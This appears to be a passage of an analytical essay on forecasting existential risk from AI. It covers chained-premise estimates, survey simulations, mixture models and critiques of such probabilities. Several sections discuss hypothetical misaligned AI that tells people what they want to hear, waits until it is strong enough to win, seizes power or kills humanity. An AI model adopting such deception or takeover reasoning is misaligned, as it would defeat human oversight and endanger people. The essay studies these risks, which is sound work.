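| Survey, self-described experts | about 75% | about 9.6% |

This step alone can change the answer fifteenfold, and it accounted for almost all of the difference between the survey's experts and non-experts. The comparison is rough, because the survey set no 2070 deadline and self-described experts on AI risk have usually been worried about it for some time.

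Some of the disagreement may come from how the premises are worded. A takeover that disempowered everyone would itself do more than a trillion dollars of damage, so a sudden takeover with no earlier disaster would satisfy both the fourth and fifth premises. But when Carlsmith explains his 40%, he pictures a world that has already suffered the damage and still has time to respond, which treats the damage as a precursor to takeover. A forecaster who pictures only that slower case will leave out sudden takeovers and give too low a figure.

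Most doubts about the fifth premise concern whether people could stop a power-seeking system. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) asks whether a system would seek that much power. The usual argument starts from the observation that power helps with almost any goal. Thorstad, a philosopher who also reviewed Carlsmith's report, says it does not follow that an agent will pursue power, let alone enough to disempower humanity permanently. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

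Thorstad accepts that AI systems may well be misaligned to some degree, for example by caring slightly too much about people drinking green tea. But he thinks nobody has shown that such faults grow until a system is indifferent to the fate of humanity. The known examples are small and often come from very simple systems, such as one that was supposed to stack one toy brick on another and learned to stand the brick on its end instead. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

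That refusal is weak evidence because, as Carlsmith had already argued, a capable system with bad goals would know which answers people want to hear and would have a reason to give them. Thorstad makes a stronger point when he says that severe misalignment needs its own argument, but this criticism bears more on the earlier premises than on the fifth. He restates all six as unconditional claims, whereas Carlsmith's 40% assumes that AI systems have already sought power hard enough to do a trillion dollars of damage. That assumption includes much of what Thorstad doubts, so his argument is a better reason to lower the 13.5% than the 40%.

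### Whether more steps mean a lower answer

Critics of long chains describe a multiple-stage fallacy. People hesitate to call any single step nearly certain, so a forecaster can make almost any event look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. If each step gets 80%, the overall chance is 26% with six steps, 11% with ten, and about 1% with twenty.

Carlsmith acknowledges this bias and describes two other problems. First, people struggle to fully imagine that the earlier premises are true. By the fifth premise, a forecaster should be picturing a world in which alignment proved difficult, developers deployed the systems anyway, and earlier warnings did not prevent a trillion dollars of damage. People in that world have already handled AI badly, so further failure is more likely there than it seems from the present. Second, the conclusion can come true even when a premise is false. For example,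 someone might build dangerous systems out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. The product is therefore a lower bound on the risk if the credences are sound.

Readers objected to both the estimate and its framing in the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the post in which Carlsmith introduced his work. One thought the estimate itself revealed a mistake in the method, because the world already looked on course for catastrophe unless something changed, and about 95% confidence that none would come by 2070 seemed far too high. The AI researcher Nate Soares takes a similar view in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, where he calls the report clear and well-reasoned but considers 5% "much too low". Another reader pointed out that a world can avoid catastrophe until 2070 without ever becoming safe, and thought a forecaster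 who asks only whether the world avoids catastrophe will tend to underestimate the danger.

Carlsmith replies that a single overall guess has a drawback too, since it can hide how many things would have to go wrong. A forecaster in the discussion of the draft report added that good forecasters often divide questions into conditional steps. For example, people tend to overestimate the chance that a clash between two countries ends in war, and thinking about each stage usually lowers the estimate. The same forecaster warned that a list of many fairly plausible paths to disaster can make people's estimates too high.

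As a check, Carlsmith rewrote his argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He concedes that this proves little, because he had grown used to the longer version. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) sets out the argument in four steps and combines disempowerment and existential catastrophe in the last. A forecaster who put numbers on that version would not need a separate figure for the jump from a trillion dollars of damage to the disempowerment of everyone, which is the most uncertain judgement in Carlsmith's chain.

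The superforecasters' answers allow a better test. They gave 25% to the fourth premise, 5% to the fifth and 40% to the sixth. Even if they had been certain of the first three, the six probabilities would multiply to only 0.5%, but they put the chance that all six premises are true at 1%. On broader questions, they gave a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking) arrives by 2070. If it does, they gave a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI causes an existential catastrophe by 2200. Together these imply a risk of at least 2.4%.

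The later date and looser wording explain some of that difference. Multiplying a group's typical answers for each step also may not give its typical direct answer, because the typical answer to each question may come from a different person. Even so, the group's steps imply a lower risk than its direct answers do, as the critics would predict.

The risk that lies outside the premises is harder to estimate. In the same discussion, Carlsmith said he did not think such cases made up more than about half of the total risk, and he invited critics to describe scenarios that would change his mind. If they did make up half, his estimate should have been about 10% from the start, well above what he got by adding a point or two.

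### Uncertainty inside each step

Each credence is a single number, but the people who give one are usually unsure of it, and different people give very different ones. The paper reporting the 42-person survey examined how this affects the product. The survey dropped Carlsmith's deadline and separated catastrophes caused by out-of-control AI from those that people cause deliberately. Multiplying its average answers gave a risk of 18.7%. A simulation then picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times.

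About half of the totals were below 3%, while roughly one in twenty was 50% or more. The totals cluster at the low end because one small probability makes the whole product small. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and the total stays there even if the sixth step is certain. The author summarised the 5,000 totals with a geometric mean of about 1.6%, less than a tenth of the original figure.

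This kind of mean multiplies the odds, p/(1 − p), from all n estimates, takes the nth root, and converts the result back into a probability. Very small estimates lower it a lot. The simple mean of the same simulations was about 9.6%, six times as high.

Readers objected that the geometric mean is the wrong number to use when making decisions. Suppose someone loses a bet only if two coins both land heads. One coin is fair, and the other lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, but nobody knows which. The chance of losing is then either 1% or 49%, and if both cases are equally likely, a sensible gambler would treat it as 25%. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%, and anyone who bet on that basis would lose money over time.

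The geometric mean has a good record for combining several people's forecasts of one event, but the simulated totals are not forecasts that anyone made. The survey's author replied that there might be no principled reason to prefer either mean, and that the spread mattered more. The point about the spread is fair, but if the estimates for the steps vary independently, the simple mean of the products equals the product of the simple means. Such uncertainty makes a low-risk world more likely without reducing the probability people should act on.

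The simulation has another weakness, because it treats a person's answers as unrelated to one another. Imagine two forecasters, one who gives 10% to each of six steps and one who gives 99% to each. Their totals are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If a simulation draws each step from either forecaster at random, the simple mean falls to 2.6%. Neither has changed their mind, but most of the simulated forecasters now switch between optimism and pessimism from step to step, as neither of the real ones does. The survey shows a milder version of this effect:

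| How the steps were combined | Simple mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each step from a randomly chosen respondent | 9.6% | 1.6% |
| Each respondent's own steps kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Missing answers may account for part of the difference between the rows. All four figures describe the opinions of the same 42 people, yet the highest is about eleven times the lowest. The 1.6% figure is the hardest to defend as a basis for decisions because it mixes different respondents' answers together and then uses the mean that gives the most weight to the lowest totals.

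### Asking how humanity survives

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, instead builds the chain from four ways humanity could avoid destruction by AI. Scientific barriers could prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity could ban the research needed to make it so powerful. If extremely powerful systems do appear, their goals could keep them from destroying humanity, or people could reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Humanity is destroyed only if all four layers of protection fail.

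To estimate the risk, they assume that the earlier layers have failed and ask how likely the next one is to work. If f stands for the chance that a layer fails on that assumption, then

P(destruction) = f₁ · f₂ · f₃ · f₄.

With even odds at each of the four layers, the risk is 6.25%. To lower it to 1% with equally good layers, each would have to succeed about 68% of the time after the others had failed. To lower it to 0.1%, each would have to succeed about 82% of the time.

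Cappelen and colleagues argue that optimists would need unreasonable confidence to rule out a significant risk, and they raise a separate difficulty for each layer. The money and talent pouring into AI make a scientific dead end less likely. A ban would need worldwide agreement, even though every country and company would have something to gain by breaking it. The goals of powerful systems may well conflict with human ones, because resources are scarce and people plan to control the systems. Oversight would have to stay reliable for a very long time as the systems became more capable.

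This approach shifts the burden of proof to people who dismiss each story of disaster as speculative. They now have to say what would save humanity, and their answer may be speculative too. The estimate is still a product of conditional probabilities, so the number of steps matters as much as before. A forecaster who always answers "even odds" will get about 6% from four layers and about 3% from five. The layers may also share weaknesses. Governments that could not agree on a ban might be equally bad at oversight. If so, the later failure probabilities should be higher than they would be for each layer considered alone.

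The results would not be directly comparable with Carlsmith's. Cappelen and colleagues look ahead a few thousand years instead of to 2070. They count extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of the ability to make meaningful choices. They exclude a future in which AI systems hold political power but leave people largely free in their private lives, which Carlsmith would probably regard as disempowerment if it were permanent.

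### Separating catastrophe from a permanent ending

A chain can also divide the last stage of the harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates a catastrophe from a permanent ending. It defines a catastrophe as harm on the scale of a whole civilisation, without reference to the surveys' threshold of a tenth of humanity. In its main sequence, a dangerous process has serious effects, the effects spread, attempts to stop them fail, and a catastrophe follows. The catastrophe becomes existential only if humanity then fails to preserve or recover what it needs for a viable future.

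They argue that this last failure needs its own evidence, beyond evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe. People live in many places and very different conditions, and some might adapt even to an unprecedented disaster, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why escape, adaptation and recovery would all fail.

Carlsmith's fifth premise combines the two judgements, because it requires the disempowerment to be permanent. His 40% could mean a 50% chance that AI systems take power from nearly everyone and an 80% chance that nobody ever takes it back. It could also mean an 80% chance that they take power and a 50% chance that the loss is permanent. These two readings imply different policies, since better preparation for recovery would achieve more under the second, but readers can't tell them apart from a single figure.

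Sienicki and Sienicki also describe a route to total loss without a catastrophe, gradual disempowerment, in which people hand over important decisions to AI. The disempowerment becomes permanent once people have no realistic way to regain their influence. In the formula for the chance of total loss, this route belongs in the second term, which covers cases without an earlier disaster.

Carlsmith's chain probably misses most of this route. He recognises that AI systems could gain power peacefully, by providing things people want, but his fourth premise still requires more than a trillion dollars of damage. If the economy kept growing throughout the handover, there might never be such a loss.

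The paper gives no probabilities. It argues that misaligned AI, deliberate misuse, careless organisations and competitive pressure lead to harm in different ways, so a single list of factors to multiply would be misleading. A forecaster who accepted this would need to build a separate chain for each route and allow for overlaps between them. Carlsmith's 5.1% covers only one route. Adding three more at an invented 2% each would bring the total to about 11%, or somewhat less if the routes overlapped. Each added route would also need its own guess about how moderate harm becomes total. Metaculus forecasters avoid listing routes by chaining questions about death tolls, but such a chain leaves out disempowerment without deaths.

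## The view that total loss is a separate kind of event

Some forecasters expect smaller harms and total loss from AI to come from different systems. They therefore think it is wrong to estimate the risk of total loss by starting from a smaller harm and working upwards, as a fitted curve and a chain of conditional steps both do. An AI too weak to overpower humanity might do little visible damage, while one that could overpower humanity would have little reason to stop part way. Outcomes would then cluster at two ends, with few people dead or nearly everyone dead, and forecasters could learn very little about the chance of the worst disaster from how often moderate ones happen.

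The idea has a long history in writing about existential risk. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who treats an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event" rather than a combination of events that is bad overall. Kasirzadeh calls the AI version the decisive hypothesis and argues that it overlooks a slower path to catastrophe.

### Why a powerful AI might not stop part way

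One reason an AI might leave no survivors is that people who had built one superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) might build another, which could threaten the first. The online essay *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that killing people would be much easier than monitoring them well enough to stop every such attempt, because they would try to evade the monitoring.

Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, adds that people would resist desperately if an AI's industry were about to boil the oceans. Either they would defeat the AI early, or it would exterminate them to remove the threat. For billions to die and the rest to survive, the AI would need an oddly exact degree of concern for people. It would have to care enough to choose a less efficient way of taking power that spared the rest, but too little to mind killing billions as a side effect.

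Levin also expects defences to hold for a while and then fail completely. Hospitals keep pandemic deaths low until patients overwhelm them, and deaths can then rise more than tenfold. An army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy until it loses.

His most concrete comparison is with airliner accidents. The great majority kill nobody. Of those that kill anyone, roughly half kill everyone on board, and only a small minority kill something like 35% or 50% of the passengers. The comparison shows that outcomes can cluster at two extremes, but everyone in an airliner is in one place and suffers much the same forces, while people live on every continent. Investigators also know how common total losses are because they have counted many of them, which they could not have learned from hard landings alone. AI forecasters have no such count and must work from less severe incidents.

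Levin gives a 63% chance that superintelligence kills fewer than 1% of people and a 29% chance that it causes extinction or leaves a tiny, wholly disempowered remnant. The remaining 8% covers everything in between, so even he doesn't rule out an intermediate outcome. If at least 1% of people die, his figures imply a 22% chance of such an outcome.

### The dispute over a tenth of humanity

An online exchange shows how far this picture departs from a fitted curve. Grilo, who fitted the curves to six centuries of conflict deaths, questioned a blogger whose off-the-cuff figures were a 30% chance that AI causes extinction and perhaps a 20% chance of superintelligent AI within ten years. Grilo multiplied these to get a 6% chance that everyone dies within the decade. He calculated from the average exponent for wars, 1.60, that a disaster has a 2.5% chance of becoming ten times as large. A 6% chance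 of extinction would therefore require a 239% chance of losing a tenth of humanity, which is impossible.

The 239% seems to come from a mistake. Grilo raised 0.1 to the power 1.60, but when the exponent a is 1.60, the probability of losing at least a given share of humanity falls with the power a − 1, which is 0.60. A tenfold rise in the share lost then divides the probability by about 4, so a 6% chance of extinction implies a 24% chance of losing at least a tenth of humanity. That is possible, but far from what the blogger believed.

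The blogger replied that superintelligent AI would kill either everyone or no one, so its death toll would not follow a power law. He or she put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing 10% of humanity within ten years at only about 1 in 1,000. Such a catastrophe might happen, for example, if a country gave an AI control of its nuclear weapons and the AI bombed several cities, but the blogger thought deliberate extinction much more likely.

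Grilo answered that he had meant a loss of *at least* a tenth, and that its chance must be higher than the chance of extinction. He is right, because extinction is also a loss of at least a tenth. The blogger's figures are consistent only if the 1 in 1,000 refers to disasters that kill around a tenth and no more. The chance of losing at least a tenth is then about 6.1%, nearly all of it from extinction.

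Grilo puts the chance of extinction in the next ten years below one in a million. He also fitted a power law to Metaculus forecasts of small AI catastrophes and estimated a 0.004% chance that an AI malfunction causes extinction before 2100. The blogger objected that other models would dominate the estimate, as critics of the war curves do. Giving the blogger's view a weight of only 1% would add 0.06 percentage points, 15 times Grilo's figure. Grilo replied that a power law already overstates the chance of extinction, as he also argues for wars. This is a fair point about where the curve ends, but it doesn't answer the claim that the curve doesn't describe extinction by AI at all.

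### A mixture of two kinds of outcome

A short formula captures the blogger's picture. Let q be the chance of total loss, here extinction. If extinction does not happen, the death toll follows an ordinary curve, and G(x) is the chance on that curve of at least x deaths. For any x up to the whole population,

P(X ≥ x) = q + (1 − q)·G(x).

Statisticians call this a mixture model. If q is 6% and G is 0.1% for 800 million deaths, the chance of losing at least a tenth of humanity is 6% plus 0.094%, and extinction accounts for about 98.5% of that total.

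The next table extends the example to lower levels, on the assumption that the curve itself never reaches extinction. The values of G in the first two rows are invented. The last column gives the escalation probability under a power law with exponent 1.60.

| Level of harm | G | Chance of reaching the level | Chance of extinction, given that level | Same, under the power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
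| 50 deaths | 60% | 62.4% | 9.6% | 0.0012% |
| 1 million deaths | 5% | 10.7% | 56% | 0.46% |
| 800 million deaths | 0.1% | 6.1% | 98.5% | 25% |

The escalation probabilities in this model can mislead. Suppose better regulation halves every value of G but leaves q unchanged. The chance of a million deaths falls from 10.7% to about 8.4%, while the chance of extinction stays at 6%, so the escalation probability rises from 56% to 72% even though no risk has increased. A forecaster who multiplied the old 56% by the new 8.4% would wrongly conclude that the extinction risk had fallen to 4.7%.

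Data on small harms have the same limitation. Suppose the record holds n incidents with death tolls x₁ to xₙ, none of them a total loss, and that each incident had a chance q of being one. The probability of that record is

(1 − q)ⁿ · g(x₁) · g(x₂) · … · g(xₙ),

where g(x) is the curve's probability of a toll of exactly x. The death tolls appear only in the factors with g, so they help a forecaster to fit the curve and leave q untouched, whether the typical incident killed five people or five thousand.

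A thousand incidents without a total loss would make any q above about 0.3% per incident hard to believe, but only if each incident could have led to total loss. On the two-cluster view, none of them could have, because no AI involved was capable of overpowering humanity.

A forecaster can still connect the two parts by assumption. If careless developers make both small accidents and extinction more likely, for example, a run of accidents would be a reason to raise q. But the forecaster would be relying on a belief about developers, not on the shape of the curve.

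### Perrier's model of a threshold

The mixture model assumes two kinds of outcome without explaining them. Catastrophe theory, the mathematics of systems that change abruptly when conditions change slightly, might explain them. Perrier's short preprint *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) applies the theory to AI.

The model begins with a control parameter, α, that varies at random. Perrier leaves open what α represents, but it might be the computing power used in training, how independently a system acts, or the strength of attacks on its safeguards. A second quantity, x, describes the state of the system, such as how misaligned it is.

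While α is below a threshold α_c, the system rests near x = 0 and returns there after a small disturbance, like a ball in a dip. At the threshold, the dip disappears and the ball rolls to a new resting place, x̃(α), which may be far away. The damage Y is zero below the threshold and g(x̃(α)) above it, where this g increases with distance from the safe state.

Perrier's main claim is that, for very large damage, the tail probability closely matches the chance of crossing the threshold. Anyone who could keep α away from α_c would then also have limited the chance of extreme harm. In symbols,

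P(Y > y) = P(α ≥ α_c + η(y)),

where η(y) is how far past the threshold α must go to cause damage y. The claim needs η(y) to shrink towards zero as y grows.

Whether the two probabilities match depends on what happens just past the threshold, and the paper makes conflicting assumptions about this. If every crossing causes at least some minimum damage y₀, then P(Y > y) equals the chance of crossing for every y below y₀. If y₀ is the death of everyone, the result is the mixture model, with q as the chance of crossing and no other source of harm.

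In Perrier's worked example, however, damage grows with distance past the threshold, so larger damage requires a larger α, and η(y) increases instead of shrinking. The example uses the landscape V = x³ − αx, whose stable state is at x = √(α/3). This value is zero at the threshold (α = 0) and grows smoothly from there, so there is no jump. Below the threshold the landscape has no stable state, although the model requires a safe one there.

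The paper also considers damage that is unlimited right at the threshold and falls off beyond it. In this case η(y) does shrink as y grows, but damage exceeds y only when α lies between α_c and α_c + η(y), so the inequality in the claim is reversed. The shrinking interval does produce a power-law tail, as Perrier says, but the chance of extreme damage falls towards zero while the chance of crossing the threshold stays the same.

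As an invented example, let α be equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, with the threshold at 94, so that the chance of crossing is 6%. If every crossing kills everyone, the chance of reaching any given death toll is also 6%. Suppose instead that deaths grow with the square root of the distance past the threshold, as the stable state does in Perrier's example, and reach the whole population only at 100. The chance of losing at least a tenth of humanity is still 5.9%, but the chance of losing at least nine-tenths is only 1.1%. Four out of five crossings would kill between a tenth and nine-tenths of humanity, a range where the two-cluster view expects almost no outcomes. A threshold therefore produces two clusters only if crossing it makes the damage jump past this middle range. Perrier gives no evidence that any real AI system has such a threshold.

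### Whether partial failures would come first

Critics of the two-cluster view expect many AI systems of unequal ability, some strong enough to do enormous damage but too weak to cause total loss. Bales describes a "Goldilocks zone" in which AI can gain power over people but still depends on their labour or can still be threatened by them. If AI improves steadily, it should pass through this zone, though Bales allows that the zone may not exist. A system that used force there could kill a great many people and then lose, because it would risk retaliation by people who still controlled other AI systems and might ally with some of its rivals.

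Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives further reasons to expect deaths on the way to a takeover. A weaker AI would find it harder to secure power without killing large numbers of people. Failed attempts could also kill many people before one succeeded. And the more rogue systems there are, the more likely it is that one of them would gain from causing mass deaths, for instance by releasing a pandemic.

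Defenders of the two-cluster view reply that a misaligned system able to judge its chances would wait until it was strong enough to win, and that a system that tried too early would be stopped early. In one online discussion, a sceptic of middling outcomes could imagine a failed AI killing millions, in something like a major industrial accident, or a successful one killing almost everybody, but asked how an AI would kill about a billion people and then stop.

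This reply holds only if every dangerous system is patient and judges its own strength well. Levin, however, expects AI to be prone to irrationality, because current systems that defy people have usually lapsed into a hallucinatory or malicious persona. He argues from this that a rogue AI might kill everyone even if doing so greatly harmed it. But an erratic system is also unlikely to wait for the right moment, so his observation is at least as good a reason to expect premature attempts. If there are many such systems, some partial failures seem likely before a total one.

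The middle of the severity range could also stay empty because AI systems kept the peace. Some writers argue that capable systems would do better by trading than by fighting, would want stable laws to protect them from one another, and would have little reason to attack people too weak to threaten them. Others reply that people with nothing to trade would lose out once the materials in their cities were worth more than their labour. In either case, death records might show nothing unusual.

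### Losing control and dying out

An AI could win without killing everyone, though the case for two clusters often equates the two outcomes. The Redwood notes, self-described as low-effort and very speculative, estimate what would happen after misaligned AI had taken effectively all power. They put the chance of extinction at about 25% and the average share of people who die at about half. Where humanity survives, they estimate that about 35% of people die, which is the kind of outcome the two-cluster view treats as rare.

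The main argument for survival is that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. An AI that cared about people even slightly might therefore spare them. The notes give about a 70% chance that such a slight motive exists and is enough. One reader accepted the reasoning but put the chance of an AI caring even a little at no more than 10–15%. This disagreement is about what AI systems would want, so a curve based on past disasters could not settle it.

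If the blogger's 6% were the chance of takeover instead of extinction, the Redwood estimate would reduce the chance of extinction to 1.5%, but the chance of disempowerment would still be 6%. So the two clusters can be hard to tell apart when a forecaster counts deaths, even if they remain distinct when the forecaster asks who holds power. Anyone who uses the mixture model has to say whether q refers to extinction or disempowerment.

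Physical obstacles also make extinction hard to cause. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, describes his team's study of how AI could kill everyone. They concluded that launching all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A combination of engineered pathogens might kill nearly everyone, but the AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. A few hundred megatons of the most potent greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable, if the AI could have them produced without anyone stopping it.

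Vermeer's team thinks an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the aim of doing so, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to win people's help and hide its plans, and the ability to keep going after society collapsed. An AI that lacked only the last might kill billions but leave survivors, which adds probability to the middle of the distribution. But the team found that none of its extinction scenarios could happen by accident. This is another reason to treat extinction as a separate kind of event, because even very large accidents would then be little evidence about extinction. It is also a reason to set q low for extinction and not to estimate q from accidents.

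### What would tell the two pictures apart

The most informative event would be a failed attempt by an AI system to take power on its own that did great damage. One such attempt that killed a million people would show that the outcome can fall between moderate harm and total loss, and several of different sizes would let forecasters start to estimate how probability changes with severity. An attack that killed a million people but was planned by humans with AI's help would be much weaker evidence, since it would show little about how much harm an AI acting for itself would do.

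The absence of such disasters is weaker evidence than their occurrence. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that harm grows gradually and that outcomes form two clusters. They expect a failed takeover with a million deaths in the next decade with 50% probability under the first view and 5% under the second. Seeing one would raise their confidence in gradual growth from 50% to 91%, while seeing none would raise their confidence in two clusters only to 66%. They would also learn almost nothing about q from a decade without one, because they should expect such a decade both if powerful AI is safe and if it is waiting to act.

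The record may also miss the relevant events. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* (2026) points out that the origin of Covid-19 remains unresolved, and that a pathogen designed with AI might carry no sign of it. The essay takes the view that superintelligence built with anything like today's knowledge would kill everyone. It attributes some of the public's hesitation to the large contrast between the harm AI does now and the harm it expects later. The two-cluster view predicts this contrast, but people would see the same thing if the later harm were never going to happen.

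A record of deaths is even harder to interpret if collapse follows Kasirzadeh's slower path. Under her accumulative hypothesis, many smaller AI harms, such as disinformation, cyberattacks, surveillance and lost jobs, gradually weaken the institutions that hold society together. Then a modest shock sets off failures that spread from one system to another until civilisation collapses permanently. Deaths could stay low until the collapse, as in the two-cluster picture, even though the small harms would have been raising q all along. To detect this, forecasters would have to measure whether institutions recover fully after each disruption, because death tolls don't include that information.

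## The view that such estimates are too weak to use

Each approach described so far depends on a number that nobody has measured. Extending a curve requires its slope beyond the worst recorded disaster, Carlsmith's approach requires a probability for his fifth premise, and the mixture model requires q. Narayanan and Kapoor think this makes the results unfit to guide governments. They made this case in 2024 in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. In autumn 2026 they republished it as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, with a new introduction in which they call current estimates "no more rigorous" than the old ones.

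Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments basing policy on such forecasts, because governments can limit people's freedom. If a government stopped companies from releasing AI models openly, for example, it would owe an explanation to everyone who lost out, and an expert's unexplained guess would not be enough. They have no objection to the forecasts as academic work or as a help to private companies, and Narayanan advises one of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panels. They see three ways for a forecaster to persuade a sceptic: similar past cases, a reliable theory, or a record of accurate forecasts. They argue that none of these is available for extinction by AI.

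### No past cases and no tested theory

Narayanan and Kapoor treat the lack of comparable past cases as a matter of degree. An insurer's estimate of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% with the choice of reference class, which is tolerable. Political forecasts depend more on that choice, and forecasts of extinction by AI depend on it far more than either. People have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or whether people would lose control of it, which they consider the main uncertainties.

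Their example of a good theory is asteroid impact, where scaling up from small events does work. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can calculate how frequency falls as energy rises. Using physics and data from nuclear tests, researchers can also estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin farming worldwide. They can therefore estimate the probability of such an impact even though nobody has ever seen one, and the estimate is credible because the same physics governs small and large impacts.

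AI forecasters lack all of this for the escalation probability, P(T|M), where they need it most. They can at least hope to check P(M), because a disaster with 50 deaths either happens by the deadline or doesn't. For P(T|M) they have no cases, no law connecting small AI disasters to large ones, and no known point at which a disaster becomes irreversible. One reader of the essay added that astronomers can calculate the risk from asteroids as though nobody would try to deflect one. AI, however, wouldn't exist without human activity, and companies make their systems more controllable to sell a better product. Any escalation probability therefore includes a guess about how hard people will try to stop the harm.

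Given this objection, no one can claim to have measured the probability of escalation near total loss, whether extinction or disempowerment. The objection is weaker against an estimate built from a chain of conditions, because evidence can still inform some of the steps. For example, trends in computing are relevant to Carlsmith's first premise. His fifth premise has no such support, which may be why answers to it differed so widely.

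### How an error in the slope grows

A forecaster with no data on AI disasters can borrow a power-law exponent from other disasters, but a small error in the exponent compounds with every tenfold increase in deaths. Suppose an AI disaster has killed 800,000 people. The death toll would have to grow tenfold four times to reach all 8 billion. If the exponent is a, each tenfold increase divides the chance of reaching that toll by 10^(a−1).

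| Deaths reached | Chance if a = 1.5 | Chance if a = 2.0 | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 32% | 10% | 3.2 |
| 80 million | 10% | 1% | 10 |
| 800 million | 3.2% | 0.1% | 32 |
| 8 billion | 1% | 0.01% | 100 |

If two exponents differ by d, the estimates differ by a factor of 10^(nd) after n tenfold steps in severity. A forecaster who started from 50 deaths would need just over eight steps to reach total loss, so a half-point difference in the exponent would change the answer by a factor of about 12,600.

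A forecaster can easily get the exponent wrong by 0.5. When someone fits a power law with exponent a to n disasters, the standard error of the exponent is about (a − 1)/√n. With 16 disasters and an exponent of 2.0, the standard error is 0.25, which puts 1.5 at the very edge of the 95% interval. The forecaster would need nearly 700 disasters to get the four-step estimate right to within a factor of two.

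Still, uncertainty about the slope only widens the range of estimates. If the two exponents are equally likely, the average is about 0.5%, and most of it comes from the heavier tail, as with the competing war curves. Distrusting the slope is therefore no reason to settle on the lower number.

### The chance that the model is wrong

Long extrapolations often end in very small probabilities, and these have a problem of their own. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is really the risk *given that the argument behind it is sound*. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

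P(X) = P(X|A)·P(A) + P(X|not A)·P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw and, if it does, a one in a thousand chance of the disaster. The chance that the report is flawed and the disaster happens is then one in a million, so the reader's estimate should be about a thousand times the report's. The assumed rate of flaws is, if anything, low. One statistical model suggested that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that the top ones do.

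The main examples come from particle physics. A safety analysis for a collider at Brookhaven in the United States put the chance of creating a form of matter that could consume the Earth at below 2 in a billion a year. The argument had about 30 steps, and even if each had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, over a million times the calculated risk. After the collider had been running for five years, two researchers found a flaw in the analysis. It had counted the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would have been alive to observe the alternative. Their corrected estimate was still below one in a trillion a year. For a later collider, a physicist spoke of a chance of disaster below 1 in 10^40. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) objects that such an estimate is far more likely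 to be wrong than the disaster is to happen.

The same correction greatly raises the smallest estimates of AI risk. The steepest terrorism curve gave a 1 in 64 million chance of extinction, given a million deaths. If there is a 1% chance that the curve doesn't apply to AI, and a 1% chance of extinction in that case, the figure rises to about 1 in 10,000, or 6,400 times higher. Under the same assumptions, Carlsmith's 5% falls only to 4.96%. Ord and colleagues say that their correction matters mainly for very low estimates. It also lowers extremely high ones, for the same reason.

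Allowing only a 1% chance that Carlsmith's argument is unsound is generous, though. If that chance were 50%, the overall estimate would depend heavily on how large the risk is if the argument is unsound. A risk of 0.1% would bring the overall estimate down to about 2.6%, while a risk of 20% would raise it to 12.5%. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* also points out that an estimate of several per cent can easily be a hundred times too high but can't be a hundred times too low.

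Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters should allow for errors in their models, but they argue that this need counts against the forecasts. No model can estimate the chance that it is itself wrong, they say, so any allowance is a guess. That is true, but making no allowance is also a guess, because it assumes that the chance of error is zero.

### Forecasts that nobody can score

Narayanan and Kapoor give two reasons why a good forecasting record can't make up for a lack of both cases and theory. First, skill on one kind of question need not carry over to another. If someone who was good at calling elections announced that aliens would land within a year, few people would believe it. Second, exaggerating rare risks barely lowers a forecaster's score under ordinary scoring methods.

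To show this, they imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other does the same but never reports less than 1%. They answer separate sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. For a 95% chance that the more accurate forecaster gets the better score, each would have to answer about a hundred million questions under the logarithmic rule, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, each would have to answer about a trillion.

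Those totals depend heavily on the set-up. If both forecasters answered the *same* questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and about 100,000 questions would be enough under the logarithmic rule. If all the questions also concerned risks below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. A patient organiser could therefore identify people who exaggerate rare risks, at least for events that happen often enough to ask about. Narayanan and Kapoor's first reason would still apply, because a good record on rare floods or bank failures might be weak evidence of skill at forecasting AI risk.

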